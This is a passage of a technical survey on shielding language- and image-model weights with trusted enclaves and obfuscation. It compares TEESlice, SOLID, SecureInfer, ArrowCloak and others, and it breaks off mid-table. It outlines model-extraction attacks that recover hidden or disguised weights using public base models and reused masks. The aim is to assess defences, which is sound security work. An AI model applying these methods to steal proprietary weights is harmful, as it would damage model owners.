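| PCIe link | The same data as in the buffer | Anyone with physical access and an analyser, for a few seconds at each startup in the case of weights | Random loading order; a confidential GPU |
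| GPU memory | Plaintext weights, often the KV cache | Owner or administrator for as long as the service runs; other tenants if isolation fails | A GPU without other tenants; software updates; ECC; scattered pages; a confidential GPU |
| GPU local memory | Small pieces of weights and activations | Other programs on GPUs affected by LeftoverLocals, just after each calculation | The chip makers' fixes; programs that clear the memory |

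## Which part of a model should be shielded, and what does the rest give away?

A company that uses partial shielding has to choose which weights to keep in the enclave, because the owner of the machine can read whatever its ordinary GPU holds. The obvious choices, such as the last layer or the largest weights, failed in tests on image models. Attackers replaced the hidden weights with weights from a public model and got copies almost as good as the originals. For a model built on a public base, training small private add-ons and keeping all of them in the enclave works much better. For a language model without a public base, hiding the first layer or two looks promising, but the main test used a fairly weak attacker.

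### Four ways to choose

Early systems for partial shielding kept only the most sensitive parts of a model in the enclave, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), but their designers differed on which parts those were.

DarkneTZ (2020) hides the last layers, which turn what the network has recognised into a decision. Serdab (2020) hides the first layers, which process the raw input. Magnitude (2022) hides the weights with the largest absolute values, wherever they are in the network, since these tend to affect the output most. SOTER (2022) hides layers picked at random, and multiplies the others by a secret number to conceal their values.

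In October 2023 Zhang and colleagues tested all four with the settings their designers had recommended. The victims were image classifiers of three designs (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16), each trained on four collections of images, which makes 12 cases. Each victim started as a public model, and its owner then fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further on private data. The attack went like this:

1. The attacker works out the victim's architecture from its exposed part and its answers.
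2. They download a public model with the same architecture.
3. They copy the victim's exposed weights into it. The parts they can't see keep their public values.
4. They show the victim some images, record its labels, and train the patched-up model on them.

The number of images the attacker could send to the victim model was less than 1% of the number in its training data. For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images of 100 kinds of object, that means fewer than 500 queries. The model returned only a label for each image, with no confidence score.

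| System | What stays in the enclave | Surrogate's accuracy relative to the black-box baseline, average of 12 cases | Surrogate's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Nothing | 4.28 times | 81.6% |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 times | 78.0% |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 times | 70.1% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 3.91 times | 74.8% |
| SOTER | Random 20% of layers | 3.76 times | 79.3% |
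| Black-box baseline | Whole model | 1.00 | 15.4% |

On CIFAR-100, SOTER hid one-fifth of ResNet18's layers, but an attacker still came within about two percentage points of the original model's accuracy. A fifth system, ShadowNet, disguises the exposed weights, but on average it protected models no better than leaving them unshielded.

The multiples depend a lot on how weak the baseline is. On UTKFace, a dataset of face images, the black-box surrogate was already right 45 to 49% of the time, so even an attacker with the whole model could only about double that. An attacker with more queries would build a better black-box copy, which would shrink the multiples without making the exposed weights any less useful. Comparing the results with those for an unshielded model is more informative. The four systems reduced the attacker's average multiple by only 6 to 12% relative to no shield.

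The DarkneTZ and Magnitude papers reported good protection, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the attackers in those papers didn't start from a public model. A public model makes the hidden weights easy to replace in both schemes. When the last layer is hidden, the attacker has all the earlier layers and only has to learn the final step, for which a few hundred labelled images can be enough. When 1% of the weights are hidden, the public values are probably close to the missing ones, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly.

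### Why no fixed share is safe

A company could respond by hiding more of the model. Zhang and colleagues also tried this, raising the hidden share step by step until the attack did no better than the black-box baseline. They measured the share by counting the multiplications and additions the enclave would have to do.

When AlexNet's layers were hidden starting from the output end, the enclave had to run 100% of the computation for two of the image datasets and 39.44% for the other two, although only the training data differed. In 35 of the 48 combinations of the four methods and 12 cases, the whole model had to be shielded.

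| Method | Average share needed against model theft | Average share needed to protect training data |
|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 82% | 17% |
| First layers | 95% | 68% |
| Largest weights | 91% | 56% |
| Random layers | 95% | 42% |

The right-hand column covers a different attack, membership inference, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a particular image was in the training data. Hiding the last layers works fairly well against this attack, and Zhang and colleagues chose DarkneTZ for its reputation in protecting training data. A company that used DarkneTZ to prevent model theft because of this success would be relying on a result about a different threat.

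Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to 20 cases in *TEESlice*, and the share of computation that had to be shielded became even harder to predict. For ResNet34, a larger relative of ResNet18, hiding the largest weights stopped theft with 5% of the computation shielded on the face collection, but 95% was needed on CIFAR-100. The company can find out how much to shield only by running the attack itself, at many settings, for every model it ships.

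Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the owner fine-tuning the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide. Fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the model, so every layer contains some of the private information, and leaving any layer unshielded exposes some of it.

### TEESlice: decide what is private before training

Their solution, TEESlice, reverses the order. The company first settles which weights will be public, and never trains those on private data:

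1. It takes a public model as a backbone and leaves its weights as they are.
2. It adds small private layers, called slices, that carry data from one backbone layer to another. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer beside it.
3. It trains the slices on the private data, along with a number for each slice that measures how much the slice matters.
4. It removes the slices that matter least and trains the rest again. It repeats this for as long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's.
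5. When the model runs, the GPU multiplies by the backbone's matrices, and the enclave handles the slices and the non-linear steps, such as activation functions.

An attacker who copies everything on the GPU gets a model that anyone could have downloaded.

The vectors passing between the enclave and the GPU could still reveal something about the slices, so the enclave disguises them. Before sending a vector h, it adds a random vector r. A matrix multiplication g is linear, which means that g(h + r) = g(h) + g(r). The enclave can therefore recover the result it wanted:

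g(h) = g(h + r) − g(r)

The company or the enclave calculates g(r) in advance, so the subtraction costs little while the model is running.

In the 12 original cases, TEESlice put 5% of the computation in the enclave on average, and the surrogate reached 1.23 times the baseline, far below 3.76. The attacker did better than the baseline in eight cases and worse in four. Some of the difference may arise because the attack started with a different architecture. When Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 questions on CIFAR-100, they found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and a fully hidden model.

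The protected models were about as accurate as ordinary ones overall, but ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%.

On a desktop with an early SGX chip and a GTX 1080 graphics card, TEESlice classified 41 to 86 images per second. That was 18 times faster on average than running the whole model in the enclave, but slower than the unprotected GPU, which classified 103 to 495. The GPU's work took under 3% of TEESlice's running time, so a faster GPU would hardly have helped. The slices, the non-linear steps and moving data between the enclave and the GPU took nearly all the rest.

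### Private slices for a language model

Language models already have a natural kind of slice. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. It leaves each large matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

output = W·x + B·(A·x)

Matrix A shrinks the vector x to a few numbers, and matrix B expands them again. The rank, r, is how many numbers A produces. Li and colleagues use these thin matrices as the private slices and remove the ones with the smallest weights.

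They are small enough for even very limited secure memory. For a matrix that turns a vector of m numbers into one of n, LoRA needs r × (m + n) weights. Applying it to all seven matrices in each layer of Llama 2 7B takes

32 × r × (4 × 8,192 + 3 × 15,104) ≈ 2.5 million × r weights.

| Rank | LoRA weights | At 16 bits | Smallest secure memory that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 million | 19 MiB | 30 MiB TrustZone reservation (MediaTek MT8173) |
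| 8 | 20 million | 38 MiB | Early SGX (93.5 MiB) |
| 16 | 40 million | 76 MiB | Early SGX (93.5 MiB) |

At rank 16, the private part is 0.6% of the model. An early SGX chip could hold the whole private part with 17 MiB to spare, even though the chip is too small for one ordinary layer.

Attention is harder to fit. If the enclave calculates it, the enclave also needs the KV cache, and 17 MiB is enough for only 34 tokens. Sending attention to the GPU in disguise doesn't work well either. Attention multiplies a query q by a key k, and both depend on the user's text. If the enclave adds a random vector to each, the GPU returns

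(q + r₁)·(k + r₂) = q·k + q·r₂ + r₁·k + r₁·r₂

The enclave needs the first term. It can compute the last term in advance, but the middle two depend on the text, and computing them takes as much work as the original multiplication.

Li and colleagues get around this by replacing some of the attention with "linear attention", which multiplies by fixed, trained matrices, so the disguise works again. Linear attention is less accurate, and they say using it everywhere would badly harm the model. Each layer therefore learns during training how much it can rely on linear attention, and the company replaces ordinary attention only where little accuracy is lost. The description of the training suggests that the linear attention matrices are trained on the private data. If so, the GPU again holds weights containing private information, which was part of the original problem.

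Li and colleagues report that the LoRA version protects language models as well as hiding the whole model would. In the original study, Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice on BART, a much smaller and older language model, using three text-classification tasks. The surrogate averaged 55% accuracy, compared with 56% for the black-box baseline and 81% with no shield.

### Choosing after training, with the public model as a guide

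*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) returns to choosing what to hide after training, but uses a measurement instead of a fixed rule. It scores each tensor (here, roughly one layer's block of weights) by multiplying how much the tensor contributed to reducing errors during training by how far the model's focus at that point has moved from the public model's. It measures that shift with heat maps of the parts of an image that influence the decision. A tensor that matters a great deal but behaves as it does in the public model needs no protection, because the attacker already has its public equivalent.

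The owner then hides the highest-scoring tensors and runs the attack, hiding more tensors until the surrogate is close to the black-box baseline. Training a full surrogate for each setting would take too long, so Sun and colleagues judge the attack by how quickly the surrogate learns in the early rounds of training.

On four image models, this held the surrogate to 1.03 times the baseline on average. The researchers used two small boards, after enlarging their secure memory to 32 and 64 MB.

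This is a better result than TEESlice's 1.23, but it is less reassuring. A model owner using TensorShield stops adding tensors to the hidden set once one particular attack stops working. The exposed tensors still contain the results of private training, so someone with a better attack could extract more from them. With TEESlice, the backbone on the GPU contains no private training. TensorShield's heat maps are also a technique for images, so a language model would need another way to compare the two versions.

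### A model with no public base

TEESlice and TensorShield both need a public base model. Many companies build on one, for example by fine-tuning Llama on medical records. But a laboratory like Anthropic trains its main models from scratch and doesn't publish any version of them. All the weights are private, so the slices to be shielded would make up the whole model.

Such a laboratory could use an open model like Kimi K3 as the backbone and put its own training into slices, but the result would be a different and probably worse product unless the open model was already close to the laboratory's own. The laboratory could instead publish a weaker model of its own as the backbone and keep the improvements private, but that would give away much of what it wanted to protect.

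The attack is also harder without a public base model, because the attacker has nothing to replace the hidden weights with. The results of 3.76 to 4.03 times the baseline therefore don't carry over to a model like Claude. Hiding a few layers might be enough for such a model, if they are the right ones.

### SOLID: hide the beginning

In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on five open language models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights. Their system, SOLID, is meant for customers like the hospital, which can't send patient data to an outside company but may want to fine-tune the model on it. SOLID hides the first layer or two and leaves the others open for the customer to train.

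The researchers assume an attacker who knows the architecture and has all the exposed weights. The attacker replaces the shielded layers with random weights, queries the victim model, and trains the copy on 51,000 examples, half from exam questions and half from general instructions. The researchers divided the copy's score by the victim's on each of 16 benchmarks and averaged the results. They call this average the distillation ratio, and a lower ratio means better protection.

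| Model | Layers SOLID hides | Ratio with SOLID | Ratio with only the last layer hidden | Ratio with all layers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | First 2 of 80 | 21.9% | 77.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | First 1 of 32 | 25.3% | 86.5% | 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | First 1 of 32 | 22.5% | 73.7% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights) | First 2 of 32 | 23.9% | 88.9% | 22.4% |

Hiding one layer at the beginning of Llama 2 7B protected it as well as hiding the whole model, while hiding one at the end barely protected it. When a copy's score is around 22% of the original's, that ratio overstates how much of the model's ability the thief gets, because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and a model that guesses still scores something. On tests that require a written answer, such as programming or school mathematics, the copies of SOLID-protected models scored close to zero. With only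 the last layer hidden, the copy of Llama 2 70B kept 59% of the original's score in programming and 80% in mathematics.

More data didn't help the attacker much against SOLID. For Llama 2 7B, going from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the ratio from 25.3% to 25.8%. With the last layer hidden instead, the same increase in data raised it from 86.5% to 96.9%.

### Why the first layers are harder to replace

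Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it receives. If only the last layer is missing, the attacker has a vector that 31 of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers have processed, and needs to learn one final adjustment. If the first layer is missing, all the other layers receive vectors unlike those they were trained on, and the error passes through the entire model.

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to back this up. It concerns a simplified transformer with attention but no feed-forward parts, and with infinitely many layers. Attention blends the tokens' vectors, so whatever the tokens have in common grows faster than the differences between them. In the proof, the common part doubles in every layer, while the differences grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1. Suppose the attacker gets one layer wrong. If enough layers come after it, the common part swamps everything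 else, all the tokens end up with the same vector, and the model can't tell one word from another. This is bound to happen if the wrong layer comes before a certain fraction of the model's depth:

α* = log₂(2 ÷ (1 + β))

With β = 0.5, for example, α* is 0.415, so the protected zone would be the first 41.5% of the layers. The researchers call the layer at this point the transition layer.

The proof supports the claim less well than it seems to. In the proof, the common part doubles whatever the weights are, including the victim's own. In the simplified model, the undamaged victim would therefore also end up with identical vectors for any input whose tokens have something in common, so the theorem can't explain why the original works and the copy doesn't.

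The experiments are better evidence, and they show a transition, but its depth varies by model. For Llama 2 7B, hiding any one of the layers before about the 14th kept the ratio near 20%, and protection weakened after that. For Mistral 7B, which also has 32 layers, the change came at the 24th. In Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, only the first pair of layers gave strong protection. In OPT-350M, an older model with 350 million weights, the best layers to hide were in the middle. Hiding the early layers worked on all five of the main models, but like the rules for image models, this rule needs to be checked for each model.

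### How many layers to hide

SOLID uses a quick test to choose how many layers to shield. It replaces the first layer with random weights and measures how badly the damaged model predicts text, with no further training. It repeats this with the first two layers, the first three and so on, and stops when the damage is within 5% of what it would be with every layer randomised. The test uses 1,500 examples and three sets of random weights.

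This measures the attacker's starting point, on the assumption that training won't take them far from it. The measure correlated strongly with the actual distillation ratio for four of the models (−0.92 to −0.98) but was nearly useless for OPT-350M (−0.33).

Hiding part of a layer is enough to fully protect some models. Mistral 7B needed about 100 million weights hidden, which is less than one layer, while Llama 2 7B needed about 200 million, or one whole layer. The share of weights that had to be hidden also varied by ability. In Llama 2 7B, hiding 1% was enough to keep the copy from doing mathematics, but blocking common-sense reasoning took 3%.

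Customers can't fine-tune the hidden layers, so hiding more than necessary limits how well they can adapt the model. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for mathematics, its accuracy fell from 29% to 21% as the number of hidden layers rose from one to five. With SOLID's choice of layers, fine-tuned models came within 4% of models that the customer could train in full. Which layer was hidden made little difference to fine-tuned performance, but hiding layers at the beginning is more practical because fine-tuning works backwards from the output and can stop before it reaches the enclave.

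### Do the hidden layers fit?

SOLID hides a small share of each model, but that share is still large for an old enclave. The sizes below for Llama 2 70B and the two Phi models are estimates based on dividing all the weights evenly among the layers.

| Model | Hidden weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 1.75 billion | 3.5 GB | 875 MB |
| Llama 2 7B | 202 million | 405 MB | 101 MB |
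| Phi-2 | 170 million | 340 MB | 84 MB |
| Phi-1.5 | 110 million | 220 MB | 54 MB |

None of these fits in an ordinary TrustZone reservation. An early SGX chip could hold the hidden layers of the two Phi models at 4 bits. Llama 2 7B's hidden layer needs one of the later chips with 192 MB. Such a chip would also have room for that layer's share of the KV cache, which takes up 64 MiB for a full conversation.

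The Xeon D, the next size up among SGX processors, has room for all of Llama 2 70B at 4 bits, so the reason to hide only two layers there would be speed.

Hiding whole layers at the beginning also keeps traffic low. The enclave reads the user's tokens, runs the first layer and sends the GPU one vector per token. For Llama 2 7B at 16 bits, each vector is 8 KB, compared with up to 4.2 MB per token when the enclave and the GPU split the work of every layer.

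### How strong was the attacker?

Huang and colleagues' attacker was weak in ways that matter for a real deployment.

The black-box baseline in the SOLID tests is a model trained from random weights on 51,000 examples. Nobody could build a useful language model that way, so any defence that matches the baseline looks excellent. A real thief facing a fully hidden model would fine-tune a good open model on the victim's answers, which would give a much better copy than 22%. SOLID may well protect a model as fully as putting the whole model in the enclave would, but the baseline is too weak for these tests to show whether it does.

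The attacker also never used a public base model, even though one of the victims was Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta fine-tuned from a base model it also published. An attacker using Zhang and colleagues' method would have replaced the hidden layer with the first layer of that base model. The two layers are probably very similar, so the copy might have worked almost immediately. SOLID is therefore a poor choice for a company that has fine-tuned a public model.

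One of the three versions of the attack deserves more study. In it, the attacker records the vectors that come out of the hidden layers and trains the replacement to produce the same ones. This did no better than the other versions against Llama 2 70B, with a ratio of 22.4%, but probably not for lack of information. Llama 2 70B uses vectors of 8,192 numbers, so if the attacker records one for every token, 51,000 examples of only 50 tokens each give about 20 billion numbers, more than ten times the number of hidden weights. A better training method might succeed, and the hospital could keep recording for years.

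### SecureInfer: dividing each layer

A model's owner can also split each layer by type of operation, with the enclave doing the sensitive steps and the GPU doing the heavy multiplication. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes the current version of this method for language models, in which the enclave transforms the private weights before they reach the GPU. *SecureInfer* splits the layers of Llama 2 in this way.

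Its headline result is speed:

| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPU only | 17.40 | 57 ms |
| SecureInfer | 8.44 | 123 ms |
| Ordinary CPU only | 2.23 | 469 ms |
| Enclave only | 1.81 | 564 ms |

SecureInfer was 4.7 times faster than the enclave alone and about half as fast as the GPU. But the test used a version of Llama 2 cut down to four layers, and the smallest full version has 32. If the time grows in proportion to the number of layers, a full 32-layer model would take nearly a second per token.

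The GPU figure is also oddly low. The card was an RTX 4090, which can read about 1,000 GB per second, so it could read all of Llama 2 7B's 16-bit weights in 13 milliseconds. But it took 57 milliseconds per token for a model with an eighth of the layers. Each later token also took as long as the first, even though the first required processing a 300-token prompt. Perhaps the software reprocessed the whole text for every token instead of using a KV cache. Either way, inefficient software probably accounts for much of the time, and the ratios between the rows may not hold for a well-built system.

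SecureInfer is also unclear about which operations ran in the enclave and which ran on the GPU. According to the abstract, the enclave handles the non-linear layers, the attention projections, the feed-forward transformations and any LoRA adapters, while the GPU does the other matrix multiplications "after encryption". But the placement table puts the activation functions on the GPU and the attention and feed-forward matrices in the enclave. If the table is right, the enclave does nearly all the work, and the speed is hard to explain. The energy measurements show the GPU using most of its energy on matrix multiplication, which suggests that it does a substantial share of the work. In that case, the GPU needs the weights in some usable form. SecureInfer's random masks hide the intermediate values that pass between the enclave and the GPU, but not the weights.

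SecureInfer's security test doesn't show what the part of the model on the GPU gives away, because the attacker never looked at the GPU. The attacker sent the model 1,000 questions and trained a smaller model, TinyLlama, on the answers. The copy matched 83% of the original's tokens without a defence and 56% with SecureInfer. But SecureInfer also adds random changes to the model's outputs. Dividing the model between an enclave and a GPU has no effect on someone who only reads its answers, so the improvement must come from those changes, which a company could make without an enclave. SecureInfer's threat model is also limited to attackers with an ordinary user's access to the device, which leaves out an owner with root access.

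The stated processor shouldn't have SGX. It is an Intel Core i9-14900KF, a fourteenth-generation consumer chip, and Intel dropped SGX from its Core line starting with the eleventh generation. The designers may have named the wrong processor, or they may have run the enclave code in SGX's simulation mode, which doesn't need the hardware and gives no protection. If they used simulation mode, neither the 1.81 tokens per second nor the 8.44 was measured in a real enclave.

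## Can the weights outside the enclave be disguised?

An enclave can disguise weights before releasing them, a technique called obfuscation. The GPU multiplies by the altered weights, and the enclave corrects the results. This saves time only if the enclave can undo the disguise with little computation, and researchers have broken most disguises that meet this condition, usually by comparing the altered weights with a public base model. Newer schemes mix the weights more thoroughly, but evidence that they are secure is still limited.

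### How a disguise works

Suppose a layer has to multiply its input X, which has one row per token, by a secret matrix W:

1. The enclave turns W into a disguised matrix O(W) and gives it to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies and returns X·O(W).
3. The enclave uses its secrets to turn X·O(W) into XW.

A very small example has one token, x = (1, 2), and a matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (2, 5). The correct answer is xW = (7, 11). The enclave disguises W with a scaling and a permutation, which is a secret reordering:

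- It multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 3. The rows are now (6, 3) and (4, 15).
- It swaps the columns. O(W) has rows (3, 6) and (15, 4).
- The GPU calculates x·O(W) = (1×3 + 2×15, 1×6 + 2×4) = (33, 14).
- The enclave swaps these back to (14, 33) and divides by 2 and 3, which gives (7, 11).

With matrices this small, the enclave saves almost no computation. But a feed-forward matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, so for each token the enclave would do 11,008 divisions and the GPU would do about 45 million multiplications.

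Slalom, the source of the 50-times figure, divides the work in the same way, but to hide the user's input. It adds random numbers to X and gives the GPU the real W, so it does not protect the weights. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes a related method in which the enclave makes a new secret transformation for every batch.

### Why not use a perfect mask?

The simplest strong disguise is to add a random matrix R of the same size as W, so that O(W) = W + R. The GPU returns XW + XR, and the enclave subtracts XR. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) call this secure but self-defeating. R has as many entries as W, so calculating XR inside the enclave takes as much work as calculating XW there, and using the GPU saves the enclave no work.

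The enclave can't calculate XR in advance either, because X depends on the user's question. But it can prepare input masks in advance, which some systems that disguise weights also need.

TransLinkGuard (2024) disguises the weights by shuffling them once with secret permutations, so the GPU gets correct results only if the vectors it multiplies are in the matching order. The enclave puts them in that order. If it returned a shuffled vector unmasked, the machine's owner could compare it with the original and work out the secret order. The enclave therefore first masks the vector with a random vector m, as TEESlice does, and later subtracts the effect of m.

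For a new m, working out that effect is again a full multiplication. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* compares this with a shortcut in which the enclave stores ten random vectors with their effects and mixes them in new proportions each time. The tests used Llama 3 8B on a server with SGX:

| | New mask every time | Mixtures of ten stored masks |
|---|---|---|
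| Secure memory per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Enclave's calculation per layer | 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Wait for the first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Tokens per second, batch of eight | 0.5 | 18.6 |

For all 32 layers, the stored masks take about 24 MB, which even an early SGX chip can hold.

The trade-off is probably less stark on a server than the slow column suggests. The enclave software used one processor thread and took over two seconds per token for one matrix in each layer. On a server like the one Chrapek and colleagues used, a company could run a whole model of about this size inside SGX much faster than that, so it wouldn't need the shortcut or the disguise. The trade-off still applies on laptops and phones.

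The enclave could instead prepare a stock of masks and use each one only once. For the seven matrices in each layer of Llama 2 7B, the masks and their products with the weights come to 65,792 numbers, or 8.4 MB per token across all layers at four bytes per number. Early SGX had enough protected memory to hold masks for only 11 tokens. The enclave could encrypt the stock and keep it in ordinary RAM, but preparing it takes as many multiplications as running the model in the enclave. This therefore helps only if the device has a lot of idle time.

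### What reused masks give away

Noise mixed from ten stored vectors looks different every time, but it always lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace. In Llama 3 8B, the masked vector has 14,336 numbers, so 14,326 independent directions never receive noise. An attacker who learns which ten directions are noisy can ignore them and see the secret order in the rest.

In the SGX comparison paper, recovering the secret order of one Llama 3 8B layer took about 6.2 minutes, and recovering that of one layer in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took about 101 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. The paper reports that the rebuilt model scored the same 82.34% as the original on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave.

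This attack needs no public base model, so it would also work against a model that a laboratory trained from scratch. The attacker has to choose the vectors that go into the enclave, which the machine's owner can do because they control all of its inputs. Storing more masks only makes the attack take proportionally longer, and using a random selection of the stored masks each time doesn't stop it.

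The researchers attacked their own simulation of a system like TransLinkGuard. The simulation reused ten stored masks, and they argue that any practical version would need a shortcut like this. The result is strong evidence against reusing masks, but it doesn't break a version of TransLinkGuard that makes a new mask every time.

Reuse also undermines a check for tampering in SOTER and TSQP, two other systems that disguise weights. Their enclaves mix test inputs with known answers into the real data, and build these tests from a small stored set. An attacker who recognises the tests can answer them correctly and falsify everything else. The enclave therefore can't trust the GPU's results, although this attack doesn't expose the weights.

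### One formula for the cheap disguises

The other way to save work is to disguise W itself with something cheaper than a full random matrix. Zhou and colleagues found that seven published schemes do this with only four operations, which fit into one formula:

O(W) = (W + S + L)DΠ

- S is a sparse mask. It changes a small fraction of the entries and leaves the others as they are.
- L is a low-rank mask. It can change every entry, but it is built from a few vectors.
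- D multiplies each column by a secret number.
- Π shuffles the columns.

In the small example, a low-rank mask could add 10 to both entries of the first column and 20 to both entries of the second. W + L then has rows (13, 21) and (12, 25), and the GPU returns (37, 71). The enclave removes the mask's effect by adding the input entries, 1 + 2 = 3, and subtracting 3 × (10, 20) = (30, 60), which leaves (7, 11). For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, removing the effect of a mask built from one pair of vectors takes about 15,000 multiplications per token, compared with 45 million for a full random mask.

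| Scheme | What it does to the weights | Form |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Changes about 0.002% of the entries | W + S |
| Magnitude | Withholds the largest 1% of the entries | W + S |
| SOTER | Multiplies a layer by a secret number | WD |
| TSQP | Hides the scaling factors of a quantised model | WD |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles rows or columns | WΠ |
| LoRO | Adds a low-rank mask that covers every entry | W + L |
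| ArrowCloak | Adds a low-rank mask, then scales and shuffles | (W + L)DΠ |

Zhou and colleagues prove that any combination of the four operations that takes little compute, in any order and number, can be rewritten in this form. Two successive shuffles amount to one shuffle, two scalings to one scaling, and the sum of two low-rank masks is another low-rank mask. Adding more of these operations therefore doesn't give a designer any disguise outside the formula.

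ShadowNet, which gave almost no protection in the 2023 tests, fits only partly. It shuffles and scales the filters of an image model, but it also uses a dense mask. To keep the overhead manageable, it sends part of the information about the mask to the GPU, where an attacker can use it.

SLIP splits each weight matrix W into a sum of two matrices, A + B, using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. The enclave keeps A, which contains a few of the strongest patterns, and the GPU gets B, which contains the rest. The enclave masks the input x as TransLinkGuard does, removes the mask's effect from the GPU's result to get xB, and adds xA to get xW.

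SLIP's exposed part, B = W − A, is also W plus a low-rank mask, because A has low rank. Zhou and colleagues didn't attack SLIP, but their findings about low-rank masks probably apply to it when the company has fine-tuned a public model.

### Why the columns stay recognisable

A column of W has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that each column of a private model points in almost the same direction as the matching column of its public base. All four operations largely preserve that direction.

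In the small example, the first column of W is (3, 2). Scaling turns it into (6, 4), which is twice as long but points in the same direction, and shuffling only changes its position in the matrix. Suppose the public base has the columns (3.1, 1.9) and (0.9, 5.2). Anyone can match (6, 4) to (3.1, 1.9) because they point in nearly the same direction.

A sparse mask changes too few entries to change a column's direction much. A low-rank mask changes the direction, but only within a small subspace. For example, adding 10 to both entries of (3, 2) gives (13, 12), but the difference between the entries is still 1. That mask hides half of the information because the column has only two numbers. A rank-8 mask on a column of 4,096 numbers would leave 4,088 dimensions unchanged.

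Zhou and colleagues built an attack on this weakness and tested it against NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak and the full formula. They attacked an image model and three language models of up to 1.54 billion weights, fine-tuned for classification tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The attacker had the public base model, labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the training data, and several copies of the weights, each disguised differently.

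| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy of the surrogate |
|---|---|
| Disguised weights, used as they are | 40 to 41% |
| Public base model only (black-box baseline) | 62.5% |
| Weights recovered from the disguise | 90.0 to 90.6% |
| The victim's real weights | 91.1% |

The disguises stop a careless thief, who would do better to start from the public model than from the disguised weights. They give almost no protection against the full attack. In all 60 combinations of model, task and disguise, the surrogate came within three percentage points of one made from the real weights.

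The several copies exist because many of these systems change their secrets regularly so that an attacker can't study one disguise for long. But each change produces another disguised copy of the same weights, and comparing the copies helps to separate the weights from the disguise. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the secrets more often can make the weights easier to recover.

Each accuracy figure comes from a single run, and none of the tasks involved generating text. Zhou and colleagues also tested only what each scheme does to a matrix, which may understate the protection from TSQP, because it also trains the model to differ from its public base. Still, the reason the attack works doesn't depend on model size. Larger models have longer columns, so a mask of the same rank covers a smaller share of them.

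### ArrowCloak and the shared direction

ArrowCloak was a response to an earlier version of this problem. Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *Game of Arrows*, showed that older disguises preserve the directions of the weight vectors, and designed ArrowCloak to turn them. It replaces each column w with

p·w + q·v

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and v is a secret vector that all the columns share. Sharing v keeps the cost low. The enclave multiplies the input by v once and uses the result to correct every column. For BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, this takes 0.2% of the multiplications needed to run the protected matrices inside the enclave.

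The shared vector v is also ArrowCloak's weakness, because it is the most prominent pattern in the disguised matrix. ArrowCloak makes v by adding up many columns of W, so v is long, and it appears in every disguised column. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports finding v's direction to within 0.032 degrees in every layer tested. Removing that direction makes the columns match the public base again.

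This attack needs only one disguised copy of the weights and no queries to the model. It restored at least 99.92% of the columns to their correct places in all six cases tested. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the attacked model for 94 to 99.5% of inputs, and the attack on BERT-base took less than 12 seconds.

ArrowCloak's designers had also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem used in modern cryptography. In LWE, someone has to find secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. To prove their claim, the designers would have had to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. Instead, they rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble LWE, with the changes from fine-tuning as the errors. This resemblance doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because many easy problems can be written to look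 like a hard one. LWE's errors are also random and independent of everything else, unlike changes made by training. In BERT-base, these changes passed the designers' statistical tests in every layer, but the attack still put every column in its correct place.

A company could use more shared vectors in the mask, but the enclave would have to do more computation. With BERT-base, the rebuilt model gave the same answer as the victim on 95.5% of inputs when the mask had 64 vectors, 74% with 256 and 48% with 512. The task had two possible answers, so 48% is no better than guessing. But with 512 vectors, the enclave needs as many multiplications to correct the results as it would to run the protected matrices itself.

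A larger model has the same problem. The 512 vectors cover two-thirds of BERT-base's 768 dimensions. Covering the same share of Llama 2 7B's 4,096 dimensions would take about 2,730 vectors, which is more than the break-even point of around 2,590 for its matrices.

Both this attack and the one by Zhou and colleagues depend on the right public base model. When the attacker used an independently trained GPT-2, with the same architecture but different weights, the attack placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly. ArrowCloak might therefore protect a model trained from scratch much better than a fine-tuned one. These experiments don't establish this, because the attacks were designed to use a public base.

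### Mixing the columns

If the trouble is that each disguised column comes from one original column, an obvious remedy is to blend several. Three recent schemes do so:

| Scheme | Secrets in secure memory | Speed | Evidence for security |
|---|---|---|---|
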